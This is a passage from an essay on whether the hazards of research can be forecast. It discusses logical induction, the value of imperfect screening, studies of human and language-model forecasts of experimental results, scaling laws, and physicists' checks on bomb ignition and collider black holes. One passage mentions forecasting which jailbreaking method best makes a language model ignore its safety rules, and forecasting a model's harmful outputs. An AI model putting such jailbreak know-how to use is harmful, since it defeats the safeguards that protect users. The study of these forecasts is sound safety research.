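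Finally, the harm depends on how people use the results. Early in the twentieth century, Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch developed a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Chemists could calculate how much ammonia a given temperature and pressure would yield, but they couldn't tell from the reaction whether the ammonia would become fertiliser or explosives, because that depended on whether there was a war.

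These difficulties are serious, but they don't support the original argument, because they come from open plans, human choices and later uses, none of which appear in the proofs about programs. They also create a problem for the word "only" in "knowable only by pursuing it", because pursuing the research may not be enough either. A deterministic program does the same thing every time it runs on the same input, so one complete run shows what it does. But the hazard of a research project may remain unknown for decades after the project ends, until somebody decides what to do with the findings.

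Human choice also helps the assessor, because researchers can agree beforehand to stop if they see a certain result or to submit a proposed change of direction for a new review. The assessor then has to judge only the next stage, not everything the work might lead to.

### Logical induction: prices for unproved statements

The limits on programs don't rule out giving useful odds, even in mathematics and program search, where the analogy between programs and research works best. Garrabrant and colleagues proved this in a general form by describing a program that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about what other programs will do, and improves these probabilities as it runs.

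Ordinary probability theory can't represent uncertainty about a calculation one hasn't done, because it requires certainty about whatever follows from what one knows. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the same axioms as 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be equally sure of both. A real reasoner who hasn't calculated the digit should give a 7 a probability of about 10%.

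Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Every day a slow, reliable process proves a few more theorems, and traders buy and sell at that day's prices. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) summarises the definition, the prices form a *logical inductor* if no trader that works in polynomial time and takes bounded risk can make unbounded profit. A trader works in polynomial time if the computing it does each day grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

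A list of programs that all eventually stop shows why this leads to sensible probabilities. Suppose the list is easy to write out, but the later programs run for so long that proving they stop takes a very long time. If the market priced "this program stops" at 60 cents for each new program, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect $1, and then buy the next share. The trader would gain 40 cents each time and never risk more than 60 cents. Since this would eventually earn any amount of money, a logical inductor can't keep the price at 60 cents. Its prices for new programs on the list have to approach $1, long before anyone has run those programs to the end.

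*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, compares this to the relationship between the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas without proofs. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he had good reason to trust the next one before he could prove it.

The program that sets the prices works in two stages:

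1. It goes through a list of all the efficient traders, adding one each day. It gives each a limited budget and combines them into a single firm, in which traders further down the list have less and less weight.
2. Each day it looks for prices at which the firm can make almost no profit. Roughly, if the firm wants to buy a share, the program raises the price, and if the firm wants to sell, it lowers the price. Orders must change gradually with the price, so suitable prices always exist.

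If any single trader could earn unlimited profits, so could the firm. The firm can't, so no single trader can.

The results for halting are the most relevant here. If a program never stops and nobody can prove it, the probability a logical inductor gives to "it stops" will always stay above zero. But the probability it gives to "it stops within a billion steps" falls to zero, and the same happens if the limit increases every day, as long as some program can compute the limit. If Antihydra, the six-state machine that almost certainly runs forever, does run forever, a logical inductor will stop expecting it to halt within any such limit, whether or not a proof exists. An assessor who wants to know whether something will go wrong in the next fifty years needs this kind of answer.

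Logical inductors can give reasonable prices even to statements designed to defeat them, such as one that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A low price makes this statement true, so the share was underpriced, while a high price makes it false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of such statements approach 50 cents. That price fairly reflects the uncertainty, but it doesn't help anyone who has to act on it. So the no-odds reading does hold for questions whose answers depend on the forecast in this contrary way, but most questions about hazards don't depend on it like that.

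### What logical induction leaves out

Garrabrant and colleagues call their method "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and has no way to direct more of it to the questions that need it. They don't specify how long the program takes, because that depends on the order in which it lists the traders.

A deeper problem is that the guarantees apply in the long run, and nobody can compute how long that is. Suppose a program could always give a day after which the price of a provable statement stays within a given distance of $1. One could then decide whether any given statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking the price against the deadlines for smaller and smaller distances. The search eventually finds a proof if there is one, and otherwise the price settles somewhere below $1 and is eventually too low after a deadline. Since no program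 can decide provability, no program can compute the deadlines. Someone who looks at today's price therefore has no general way to tell whether it is close to its final value.

Ganguly argues for a related limit, that no computable agent can work out in general how far ahead its own predictions of chaotic systems are accurate, but only sketches a proof. The limit would apply only to methods meant for all such systems, because the formula for T gives the answer for a particular system once someone has measured how fast its errors grow.

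In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show that several natural ways of assigning probabilities to all the statements of arithmetic are impossible to compute, which may look like the opposite of what Garrabrant and colleagues concluded. One of these ways gives every true statement probability 1. Computing it would define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which the logician Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Weaker requirements helped, but the most natural weakening still gave probabilities that no program can compute.

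The two results are compatible. A logical inductor's final prices, after infinitely many days, are also impossible to compute, but its prices on any particular day are computable, and a real assessor needs only those.

The most important limit of logical induction for judging research is that it deals only with logical uncertainty. It can give odds on what a known program will do, but not on whether a new compound damages the liver, because no proof from the axioms of arithmetic will settle that. Still, "no program decides this question in every case" does not imply "nobody can give sensible odds", because halting is the standard example of such a question and logical induction, a computable method, gives sensible odds on it.

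### What an imperfect screen is worth

At best, real assessors have a screening method that is right more often than chance, not certainty or a logical inductor. Suppose 10 of 1,000 research directions are dangerous, and the method catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Passed | 2 | 891 | 893 |
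| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

More than nine out of ten flags are false alarms. Before the screening, any given direction had a 1% chance of being dangerous. Afterwards, the chance is 7.5% for a flagged direction and 0.22% for one that passed. The screening therefore cuts the chance that a permitted direction is dangerous by a factor of about 4.5, without predicting any exact outcome.

The Brier score hardly reflects this. Someone who says "1%" about every direction has an expected score of 0.0198, compared with 0.0188 for someone who uses the two screened probabilities. When dangerous cases are rare, average accuracy is a poor guide to how useful a forecast is.

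The screen's value depends on how much harm a dangerous project would do if the screen missed it. We can set the benefit of one harmless project at 1 and assume that every dangerous project that goes ahead causes a disaster and, for simplicity, that the losses add up.

| Cost of one disaster | Best policy without the screen | Best policy with the screen | Gain from screening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
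| 10 | Permit everything (890) | Permit everything (890) | 0 |
| 50 | Permit everything (490) | Permit what passes (791) | 301 |
| 200 | Ban everything (0) | Permit what passes (491) | 491 |
| 1,000 | Ban everything (0) | Ban everything (0) | 0 |

The screen changes the decision only if a disaster does about 12 to 446 times as much harm as a harmless project does good. If the ratio is lower, even the flagged directions are worth the risk, and if it is higher, even those that passed are too dangerous, because two disasters outweigh 891 successes.

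If a single miss would be catastrophic, the bottom row applies, and this screen isn't good enough to justify permitting everything that passes. If there are ten dangerous directions and the screen has an independent 20% chance of missing each one, the chance of catching all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. To have a 99% chance of catching all ten, the screen would need about a 99.9% chance of catching each one.

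The screen can still be useful if people permit fewer directions. If they choose 50 at random, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 40% when they choose from the original 1,000 and 11% when they choose from those that passed. They could also reserve their most expensive precautions, such as sealed trials, for the 107 flagged directions, which include eight of the ten dangerous ones.

Or they could add a second screen. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, about 802 harmless directions and 0.4 dangerous ones will pass both on average. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1,000, permitting these directions has a net value of about 402, whereas with one screen the best policy was to ban everything.

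Independence is hard to achieve, however, because two committees that read the same proposals and know the same science will tend to miss the same things. In 1890, before X-rays were discovered, a second committee would have been no better than the first at anticipating X-ray burns. A second screen helps most if it uses a different method, such as testing a small sample when the first committee only read a plan.

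The example also assumes that people know the screen's error rates. The figures here are invented. Records of how well people have forecast research are a better guide to real error rates, but they contain few catastrophes. If a screen has been tested on only ten dangerous cases and caught eight, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from 44% to 97%. At 44%, it would miss, on average, between five and six of the next ten dangerous cases.

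## How well research results have been forecast

Researchers have tested forecasts of many kinds of results, from how fast volunteers press keys to how well an antibody binds a virus. Few of these tests concern hazards, but they show how accurate forecasts can be.

### A key-pressing experiment

DellaVigna and Pope (2017) ran one of the first large tests of such forecasts, reported in *Predicting Experimental Results*. They paid nearly 10,000 people online to press the "a" and "b" keys in turn for ten minutes and score as many points as they could. The task had 18 versions, which differed in one paragraph of the instructions. Some versions offered a bonus, and others relied on motives such as comparison with other people. The two economists gave academic experts the results of three versions and asked them to forecast the other 15. The experiment was over by then, but the economists had not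 looked at the full results, so they could not leak them.

The average of the 208 experts' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the real results (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). Individual experts generally did much worse, and the average was more accurate than 96% of them.

Averaging forecasts works because personal errors partly cancel. Suppose each expert's forecast has a personal error of typically 30 points, plus an error of 10 points that all the experts share. The average of n forecasts then has an expected squared error of 10² + 30²/n, which gives a typical error of about 32 points for one expert, 17 for five and 10 for all 208. Adding more experts would hardly help, because averaging doesn't remove the shared error.

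Professors with more citations and people who had worked on the topic forecast no better than their junior colleagues. Students and online workers ranked the versions as well as the experts did but were worse at guessing the actual scores.

Later studies of social science forecasts reported less favourable results. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was again quite predictive, but forecasters expected larger effects than the researchers found. According to *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022), behavioural scientists predict behaviour no better than simple rules of thumb, and often worse.

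These findings are compatible because correlation does not depend on the scale of the forecasts. If a forecaster predicts every effect to be exactly twice its true size, the forecasts correlate perfectly with the true effects, but each one is wrong by the full size of the effect. Someone who always predicted no effect would be wrong by the same amount.

Language models have also overestimated effect sizes. Bickley, an economist, describes a study led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar in which GPT-4 forecast the results of 70 American experiments. The forecasts correlated strongly with the results, but the predicted effects were around twice the real size. Halving the predicted effects can correct for this bias if the next experiment resembles the earlier ones.

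### Choosing between two answers

For *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 summaries of recent neuroscience papers and wrote a second version of each with a substantially different result. Forecasters had to pick the real one from each pair. Language models were right 81.4% of the time on average and 171 human experts 63.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they must have used the description of the background and methods.

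Tests of this kind, like multiple-choice exams, give the forecaster a large advantage because the true result is already on the page. A person who would never have thought of it may still recognise it as the more plausible of two. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, call this task easy and set a harder one. They described two competing methods from AI research, without results, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks.

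Their forecaster was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which they trained further on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected to a search tool for older papers. It chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 pairs, each of which included at least one method published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Without the extra training, it was right about half the time.

The comparison with people is based on much less evidence. On 45 pairs about language processing, the system scored 64.4% and the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%, a difference of seven pairs. Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas. It got 21 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

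A modest forecast can still be useful if it takes little work. Specialists had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of those unpublished ideas, while the system needed only a description. If its success rate holds up, the system is a counterexample to the no-shortcut reading for anyone who needs only probabilities.

### Forecasting sizes and rankings

By 2026 researchers were setting tasks in which the text provided did not contain the answer. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the plans economists had registered before their experiments and asked for the size of each effect. The models had no internet access, and Vivalt used only papers whose findings first appeared after the models' knowledge cutoff.

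She measured effects in standard deviations, a unit of spread, so that she could compare effects on such different outcomes as income and school attendance. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations moves a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. Half of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts on 862 questions from 21 papers were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported result.

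Small errors are less impressive if most effects are small, so the baselines matter:

| Forecast | Average squared error |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect, every time | 0.040 |

The model therefore removed nearly half of the error that comes from always predicting zero. Some of the rest is noise in the experiments, which no forecaster could have predicted.

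Laboratory work is harder to forecast. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to rank the outcomes of real experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. In one task, the agent had to rank 13 versions of a chemical reaction, which differed only in one additive, by how much product each would yield. Agents had up to eight hours, a fast processor and supervised access to the web.

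A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. On 100 tasks from published papers, the best agent averaged 0.478 and the worst 0.227. These scores probably understate how predictable laboratory results are in general, because Tu and colleagues avoided easy trends and chose tasks partly for their difficulty. They built another 16 tasks from unpublished experiments without selecting for difficulty, and twelve of the thirteen agents ranked those significantly better than chance.

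AI research falls somewhere in between. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose 288 changes to existing programs, tested the changes, and compared the results with predictions from those three models and two others. The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt in 82% of cases. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results.

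Bansal and colleagues also found that all five models underestimated large changes. When the true change was two units, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. This happens to any forecaster with incomplete information and need not mean the forecaster is too cautious. Someone who forecasts 3.5 for every roll of a fair die has no bias, yet the forecast is too low whenever a six comes up. The same figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one unit, the real change averaged only about 0.8, so its predictions were, if anything, slightly too extreme.

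An assessor of hazards learns more by asking forecasters for the probability that the harm exceeds a given level than by asking for their best guess. Even a good forecaster's best guess will nearly always look too mild after a disaster.

### More thinking or more data

The 2026 tests suggest that forecasters mainly lack information, whereas they would mainly lack computing time if research resembled an irreducible program. In Tu and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra took 4.8 times as long at its highest setting as at its medium one but was no more accurate. The agents often ran elaborate simulations of quantities that were easy to compute but did not determine the result.

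Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, compared the effects of thinking and data directly. They collected 2,653 records of experiments on training and running language models. For one small model, they asked for a ranking of changes that the forecaster had not seen:

| What the forecaster had | Rank correlation with the results |
| --- | --- |
| Low effort, no records | 0.609 |
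| Maximum effort, no records | 0.648 |
| Low effort, records of earlier experiments on the same model | 0.892 |

In the same setting, the weakest of 13 forecasting models did better with records than the strongest did without them. Records from other training projects also helped, though less, raising the average correlation across five projects from 0.628 to 0.729.

Records of past results can also mislead. A simple statistical method predicted from the most similar past changes that a variant of a training technique called Muon would improve a model called Nanochat. The change made Nanochat worse because Nanochat already used Muon. A language model with no records predicted the loss almost exactly, since it could read the description of the starting point. An assessor who relies on comparable past cases, as people must when a hazard is new, can make the same mistake as the statistical method.

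More thinking does help. Opus 5.5's forecasts accounted for 35% of the variation in Bansal and colleagues' experiments at its lowest thinking setting and 49% at its highest. Nobody has tested what forecasters could do with unlimited computing, which might let them simulate a reaction atom by atom. But a few hundred results from neighbouring experiments help current forecasters more than extra hours of calculation do.

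This partly supports the view that one has to pursue research to learn about it, since somebody had to run the neighbouring experiments. Collecting all of Wang and colleagues' records took 171,862 hours on high-end processors. But nobody necessarily has to run the experiment in question. If that experiment is dangerous and its neighbours are harmless, an assessor can learn a good deal about it from them.

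### Knowing what one cannot forecast

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested specialists and language models on 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Some questions listed possible answers, while others asked for a number or a description. Specialists answered about 20% correctly, and the language models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 14% and 26%. A forecaster who is usually wrong can still be useful if she knows which of her forecasts are likely to be right.

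The specialists also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to answer each question without doing the experiment. Their accuracy was about 5% on questions with the lowest rating and about 80% on those with the highest.

Suppose the specialists had used only the lowest rating, at which 5% of answers were right, and the highest, at which 80% were. To be right 20% of the time overall, they would have given the highest rating to one question in five. Claiming a 20% chance of being right on every question gives an expected Brier score of 0.32. Claiming 5% or 80%, according to the rating, lowers it to 0.14. The answers are the same in both cases, so the whole improvement comes from knowing which ones to trust.

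Many individual results were hard to forecast, as the third reading holds, but the specialists could still usefully estimate the odds that their own answers were correct. The models in the same test could not, since they were right about 20% of the time whether or not they rated a question as feasible. They did better on questions that the specialists had rated as feasible, which suggests that the specialists' ratings reflected something about the experiments and not just the specialists' own limits.

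Other tests have given mixed results on whether confidence indicates accuracy. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that confident human forecasters were slightly less accurate than doubtful ones. Luo and colleagues' models were more often right when they were confident, while *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) warns of overconfidence in forecasts of scientific advances. Vivalt's newer models gave a range for each effect that was meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and about 80% of the ranges did. The ranges were wider for effects that proved harder to predict. An assessor therefore needs a forecaster's record on similar questions before trusting that forecaster's confidence.

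### Forecasters who make the same mistakes

AI forecasters tend to fail on the same cases. In Tu and colleagues' tests, the agents' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with each other but only 0.33 with the measurements. The agents shared simple assumptions, such as that increasing some property always increases the result, so ten of them would be a poor substitute for ten independent reviewers.

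People and models seem to make different mistakes. Luo and colleagues measured how much forecasters agreed on which neuroscience questions were difficult. The correlation was 0.75 between two language models, but only 0.15 between a model and the human experts. According to Bickley, combining human and model forecasts in the Ashokkumar study was more accurate than using either alone.

Combining forecasts from human experts and models doesn't help with a danger that is missing from both. A model trained on the experts' papers may well lack the same concepts that the experts lack.

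### Whether harms were among the outcomes

Most of these forecasts were not about danger. DellaVigna and Pope's experiment could at most tire the volunteers' hands, and Tu and colleagues asked about quantities such as chemical yields and electrical conductivity.

There are a few exceptions. One of Wen and colleagues' examples compares two jailbreaking methods, which are ways to make a language model ignore its safety rules. Predicting which will succeed more often is a forecast of a harmful capability. Economic programmes can hurt the people they are meant to help, and such harm could appear among Vivalt's outcomes as a negative effect, but relatively few effects were negative. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts that would make people less willing to be vaccinated. Bickley is concerned that someone could use such forecasts to choose the most damaging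 post.

In each case somebody had already named the harm and decided how to measure it, so the forecaster knew what to look for. Correctly forecasting which of two methods gives more of a chemical doesn't show that the forecaster would notice that the chemical is poisonous. Alexander Fleming was growing bacteria when he noticed that a mould on one dish was killing them, which led to penicillin. A list of possible outcomes that covered only the bacteria would have left out the mould's effect on them.

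Sehwag and colleagues' questions without listed answers come a little closer to testing this. Models generally scored lower on them than on multiple-choice questions, so some of their success on multiple-choice tests comes from seeing the possible answers. But even the questions without listed answers specified what the researchers had measured.

The tests also leave out research that changed course. Nearly all of them use finished experiments whose results were hidden from the forecaster. This is a fair test of forecasting, but an experiment that was abandoned for something more interesting has no result to hide. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) tries to forecast which topics researchers will choose, using papers that already existed. The paper says that a stronger test would freeze the models and their forecasts before anyone collected the papers.

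### Grant scores and later output

Funding agencies routinely forecast the yield of research by having reviewers score proposals. Two analyses of these scores reached opposite conclusions from the same American data.

In a 2015 paper in *Science*, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 grants that the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, awarded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with better review scores led to more publications, citations and patents. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after they allowed for each scientist's record and institution.

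A year later, the microbiologists Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the data in *eLife*. They kept only the 102,740 grants that reviewers had ranked in the top 20% of proposals, because only those proposals were competing for money by then. They found that, within this group, the scores poorly predicted which grants would be productive.

Both conclusions can be right. Li and Agha asked whether better scores go with more output on average, and they had enough grants for even a weak trend to show clearly. Fang and his colleagues asked whether scores can separate one good proposal from another. If the correlation between score and output is 0.1 and both follow a bell curve, the better-scored of two randomly chosen grants will be the more productive one only 53% of the time. The trend is even weaker among top proposals alone, just as height matters less among professional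 basketball players than among everyone who would like to be one.

Neither analysis includes proposals the agency rejected, so neither can show how well reviewers spot hopeless ones. They also show nothing about hazards, because nobody counted harmful results separately. A paper on how to make a virus more dangerous might attract many citations and so count as a success.

### Expected and unexpected discoveries

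Citation records cover far more research than any forecasting contest. *Prediction and it limits for scientific discovery* (Clauset, 2021) presents a 2017 *Science* essay by Clauset, Daniel Larremore and Roberta Sinatra. The essay introduces the "science of science", which uses data on papers, careers and grants to study how discoveries happen.

Researchers in this field have found some regularities. For example, papers that already have many citations tend to attract more. In 2016, Sinatra and colleagues reported that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of their papers. A scientist's earlier work therefore gives some idea of how successful their best paper will be, but not of when it will appear.

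These regularities concern how much attention research gets, but an assessor needs to know what the research will find. The 2017 essay gives no method for predicting that, only a picture that arranges 17 discoveries by how unexpected they were, given what people already knew. Gravitational waves, the structure of DNA and the human genome sequence are among the expected ones, because theory and evidence had built up to them over years. The most unexpected include penicillin, gene editing with CRISPR and the faint radiation left over from the early universe.

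The arrangement is a judgement made in hindsight, so it can't show what share of discoveries anyone foresaw. It also describes only the discoveries, not their consequences. Scientists expected to sequence the human genome long before they did, without knowing everything people would do with the sequence. A large, expensive project usually has a known target because somebody had to justify the expense, so its main result is easier to forecast than its side effects.

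### Scaling laws

The most successful forecasts of research results concern the performance of large language models. Training one is expensive, so companies want to know beforehand how good it will be. They usually train a series of smaller models, fit a curve to their results and extend it to the larger model.

The quantity that follows such a curve best is the *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gave the correct next piece a probability p, the loss for that piece is −ln p, and the overall loss is the average over a great deal of text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to more than 400 models:

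L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of pieces of text it learns from. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict perfectly what a writer will say next. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

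| Adjustable values | Pieces of text | Forecast loss | Typical probability of the correct next piece |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 | 7.6% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 14% |

The second model takes about 4,900 times as much computing to train as the first. Epoch AI, a research group, later found that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted their constants poorly, and it published quite different ones. The new constants barely change the two forecasts, which become 2.53 and 1.97.

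In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had accurately forecast the loss of its model GPT-4 from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. This is strong evidence that small computations can predict the result of a much larger one, at least for this quantity.

A language model's loss is predictable for much the same reason as the pressure of a gas. It averages over an enormous number of small predictions about grammar, geography, arithmetic and other subjects. An important skill may affect only a tiny share of these predictions. Like coarse-graining, averaging keeps the general pattern and discards detail, including most of what someone worried about a particular dangerous skill would want to know.

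### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called such abilities *emergent* and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models' results.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way people score the tests. Suppose an answer has ten digits, and the model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, steady improvement looks like this:

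| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The right-hand column alone shows almost no improvement and then a sudden jump. The left-hand column, which gives partial credit, improves gradually, so a forecaster can extend it and calculate the right-hand column from it.

As Schaeffer and his colleagues argue, a smooth trend often lies behind the jump, but the jump still matters. A recipe for a poison may be useless until every step is correct, so the harm can still arrive suddenly. The forecaster must also have thought to test the skill, because there is no curve to extend if nobody measured the left-hand column in smaller models.

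The best forecasts of particular skills work in two steps. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024, it first forecast how much probability the model would give to the correct answers on a science exam. It then used results from existing models to convert this into a forecast of the exam score, and that forecast was only slightly too low. OpenAI had gone further with GPT-4 by recording some of its forecasts before training was complete. For a set of programming problems grouped by difficulty, it correctly forecast GPT-4's performance on most groups, but the model did worse than expected on the easiest one.

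OpenAI also described a test of reasoning about bets on which models had been getting worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extending the earlier curve would have wrongly predicted further decline. Such failures seem common. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data on how particular skills improve with scale and found a predictable pattern only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could alter the pattern completely.

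Wang and colleagues' 2026 forecasts do not show whether this has improved. They transferred records from other projects to models that were all of similar size, so the forecasts involved little extrapolation to a much larger model.

Forecasts get worse when people must also guess what others will build and when. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023, which mostly underestimated progress. In the first year, professional forecasters expected the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems to be about 13%, but it reached 50%. Machine learning researchers did better by the second year, but "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, kept underestimating progress.

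Skill at programming, exams and mathematics may contribute to some hazards, but Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic forecast harmful behaviour directly in 2025, including help with making dangerous chemicals. They tested a model on a limited number of requests and estimated the worst behaviour that would appear among up to a thousand times as many. The forecasts were fairly accurate, but they concerned wider use of an existing model, not the abilities of one that nobody had trained yet.

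### Odds on outcomes that nobody listed

Forecasters have beaten simple baselines in predicting the results of social programmes, laboratory experiments and AI research, and they sometimes knew which of their forecasts to trust. The claim that nobody can put odds on research results is therefore false for outcomes that somebody has named and can measure. The little evidence on named harms, such as jailbreaks and posts that discourage vaccination, suggests that these can be forecast too, though it comes from small parts of studies with other aims.

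A forecaster's score on listed outcomes doesn't measure whether the list was complete. A forecaster could score very well for years and then miss an important outcome because it was never listed.

An assessor can still count past surprises if someone has recorded them. If none of 405 experiments like those in *SciPredict* had led to a serious unforeseen harm, the 3/n rule would put the true rate below about 0.7%. That limit is useful for an ordinary experiment, but too high to be reassuring for a project that could kill millions of people.

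## Hazards judged before the work was done

Scientists have sometimes had to decide whether an experiment could cause a disaster before anyone ran it, and some of their reasoning survives in enough detail to check. Physicists correctly concluded that the first atomic bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere and that a particle collider would not destroy the Earth. A hydrogen bomb test in 1954 and an experiment on a mouse virus, published in 2001, turned out worse than their planners expected. Since 2024, a group of biologists has been asking that nobody ever build a certain kind of organism.

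A judgement could go wrong because people did not know the rules, did not know the conditions, or had not worked out the consequences. The theorems about programs concern only the third case.

### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

Some physicists in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, worried that an explosion might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei. The energy released could heat the next layer of air until that fused too, and so on around the planet.

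Physicists understood how a very hot gas loses energy, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other. In a report dated August 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller got round this gap by choosing the most dangerous value whenever they were unsure. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The reaction to fear most is between two nitrogen nuclei, because nitrogen is abundant and the other gases in air are more stable.
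2. Assume that nitrogen nuclei react almost whenever they collide hard enough, and that all the energy released stays in the hot air.
3. Calculate how fast the electrons in the hot air radiate energy away. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy is lost.
4. Compare the gain with the loss at every temperature.

The air always lost more energy than the reactions supplied. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at its narrowest, at over 100 billion degrees, the loss was only about 1.6 times the energy supplied.

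A factor of 1.6 is a small margin, but a bomb could not produce those conditions in a large enough volume of air. In a small volume, the products of the reaction fly out and take their energy with them. Konopinski and his colleagues considered a sphere 57 metres in radius. Heating all the nuclei in it to the dangerous temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, while the first atomic bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. They also found that in a large fireball the electrons would lose extra energy to the light passing through it, which would stop the reaction.

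The first test, Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945, a year before the date on that report, so the physicists may have reasoned somewhat differently at the time. According to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said in 1991 that the physicists had already known ignition was impossible. Teller was a little less definite. In October 1945 he wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions depended on longer extrapolations from known facts.

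In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood confirmed the earlier safety judgment by a wide margin when they calculated what it would take to ignite an ocean. The water would need about twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as real seawater has, and even then the bomb would have to release 20 million megatons, 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded.

The physicists did not know one of the rules, the reaction rate of nitrogen, but they could still judge the hazard because an upper limit on that rate was enough. At the end of their 1946 report, they allowed that some more complicated form of burning might sustain itself, and they asked for more work because the argument was complex and the experimental data were poor.

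Before a planned underwater test of an atomic bomb in 1946, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, warned that the bomb might start a fusion reaction in the water. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he made the more general objection that in new territory even the best mind "has not imagination enough to envisage what might happen". A calculation cannot fully answer this objection, because it covers only the processes that somebody thought to include.

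### Whether a collider could destroy the Earth

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, collides protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. Before it started, critics feared that a collision might produce a microscopic black hole that would sink into the Earth and consume it. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once by giving off radiation, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, but nobody had observed this happening.

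Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth and other bodies, and some produce collisions at least 30 times as energetic as the LHC's. If such collisions made black holes that could destroy a planet, the Earth should have been destroyed long ago. This comparison is incomplete, because whatever a cosmic ray produces keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through the planet, whereas a head-on collision between two beams could leave a black hole almost at rest.

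Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, closed this gap in stages. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the structure of the case:

1. Several different physical theories imply that tiny black holes decay quickly.
2. Suppose they don't. A black hole that carries an electric charge interacts strongly with matter, so the Earth would stop even a fast one made by a cosmic ray, and the Earth is still here. Only black holes that quickly lose their charge could be dangerous, and present physics suggests that a black hole able to do that would also decay.
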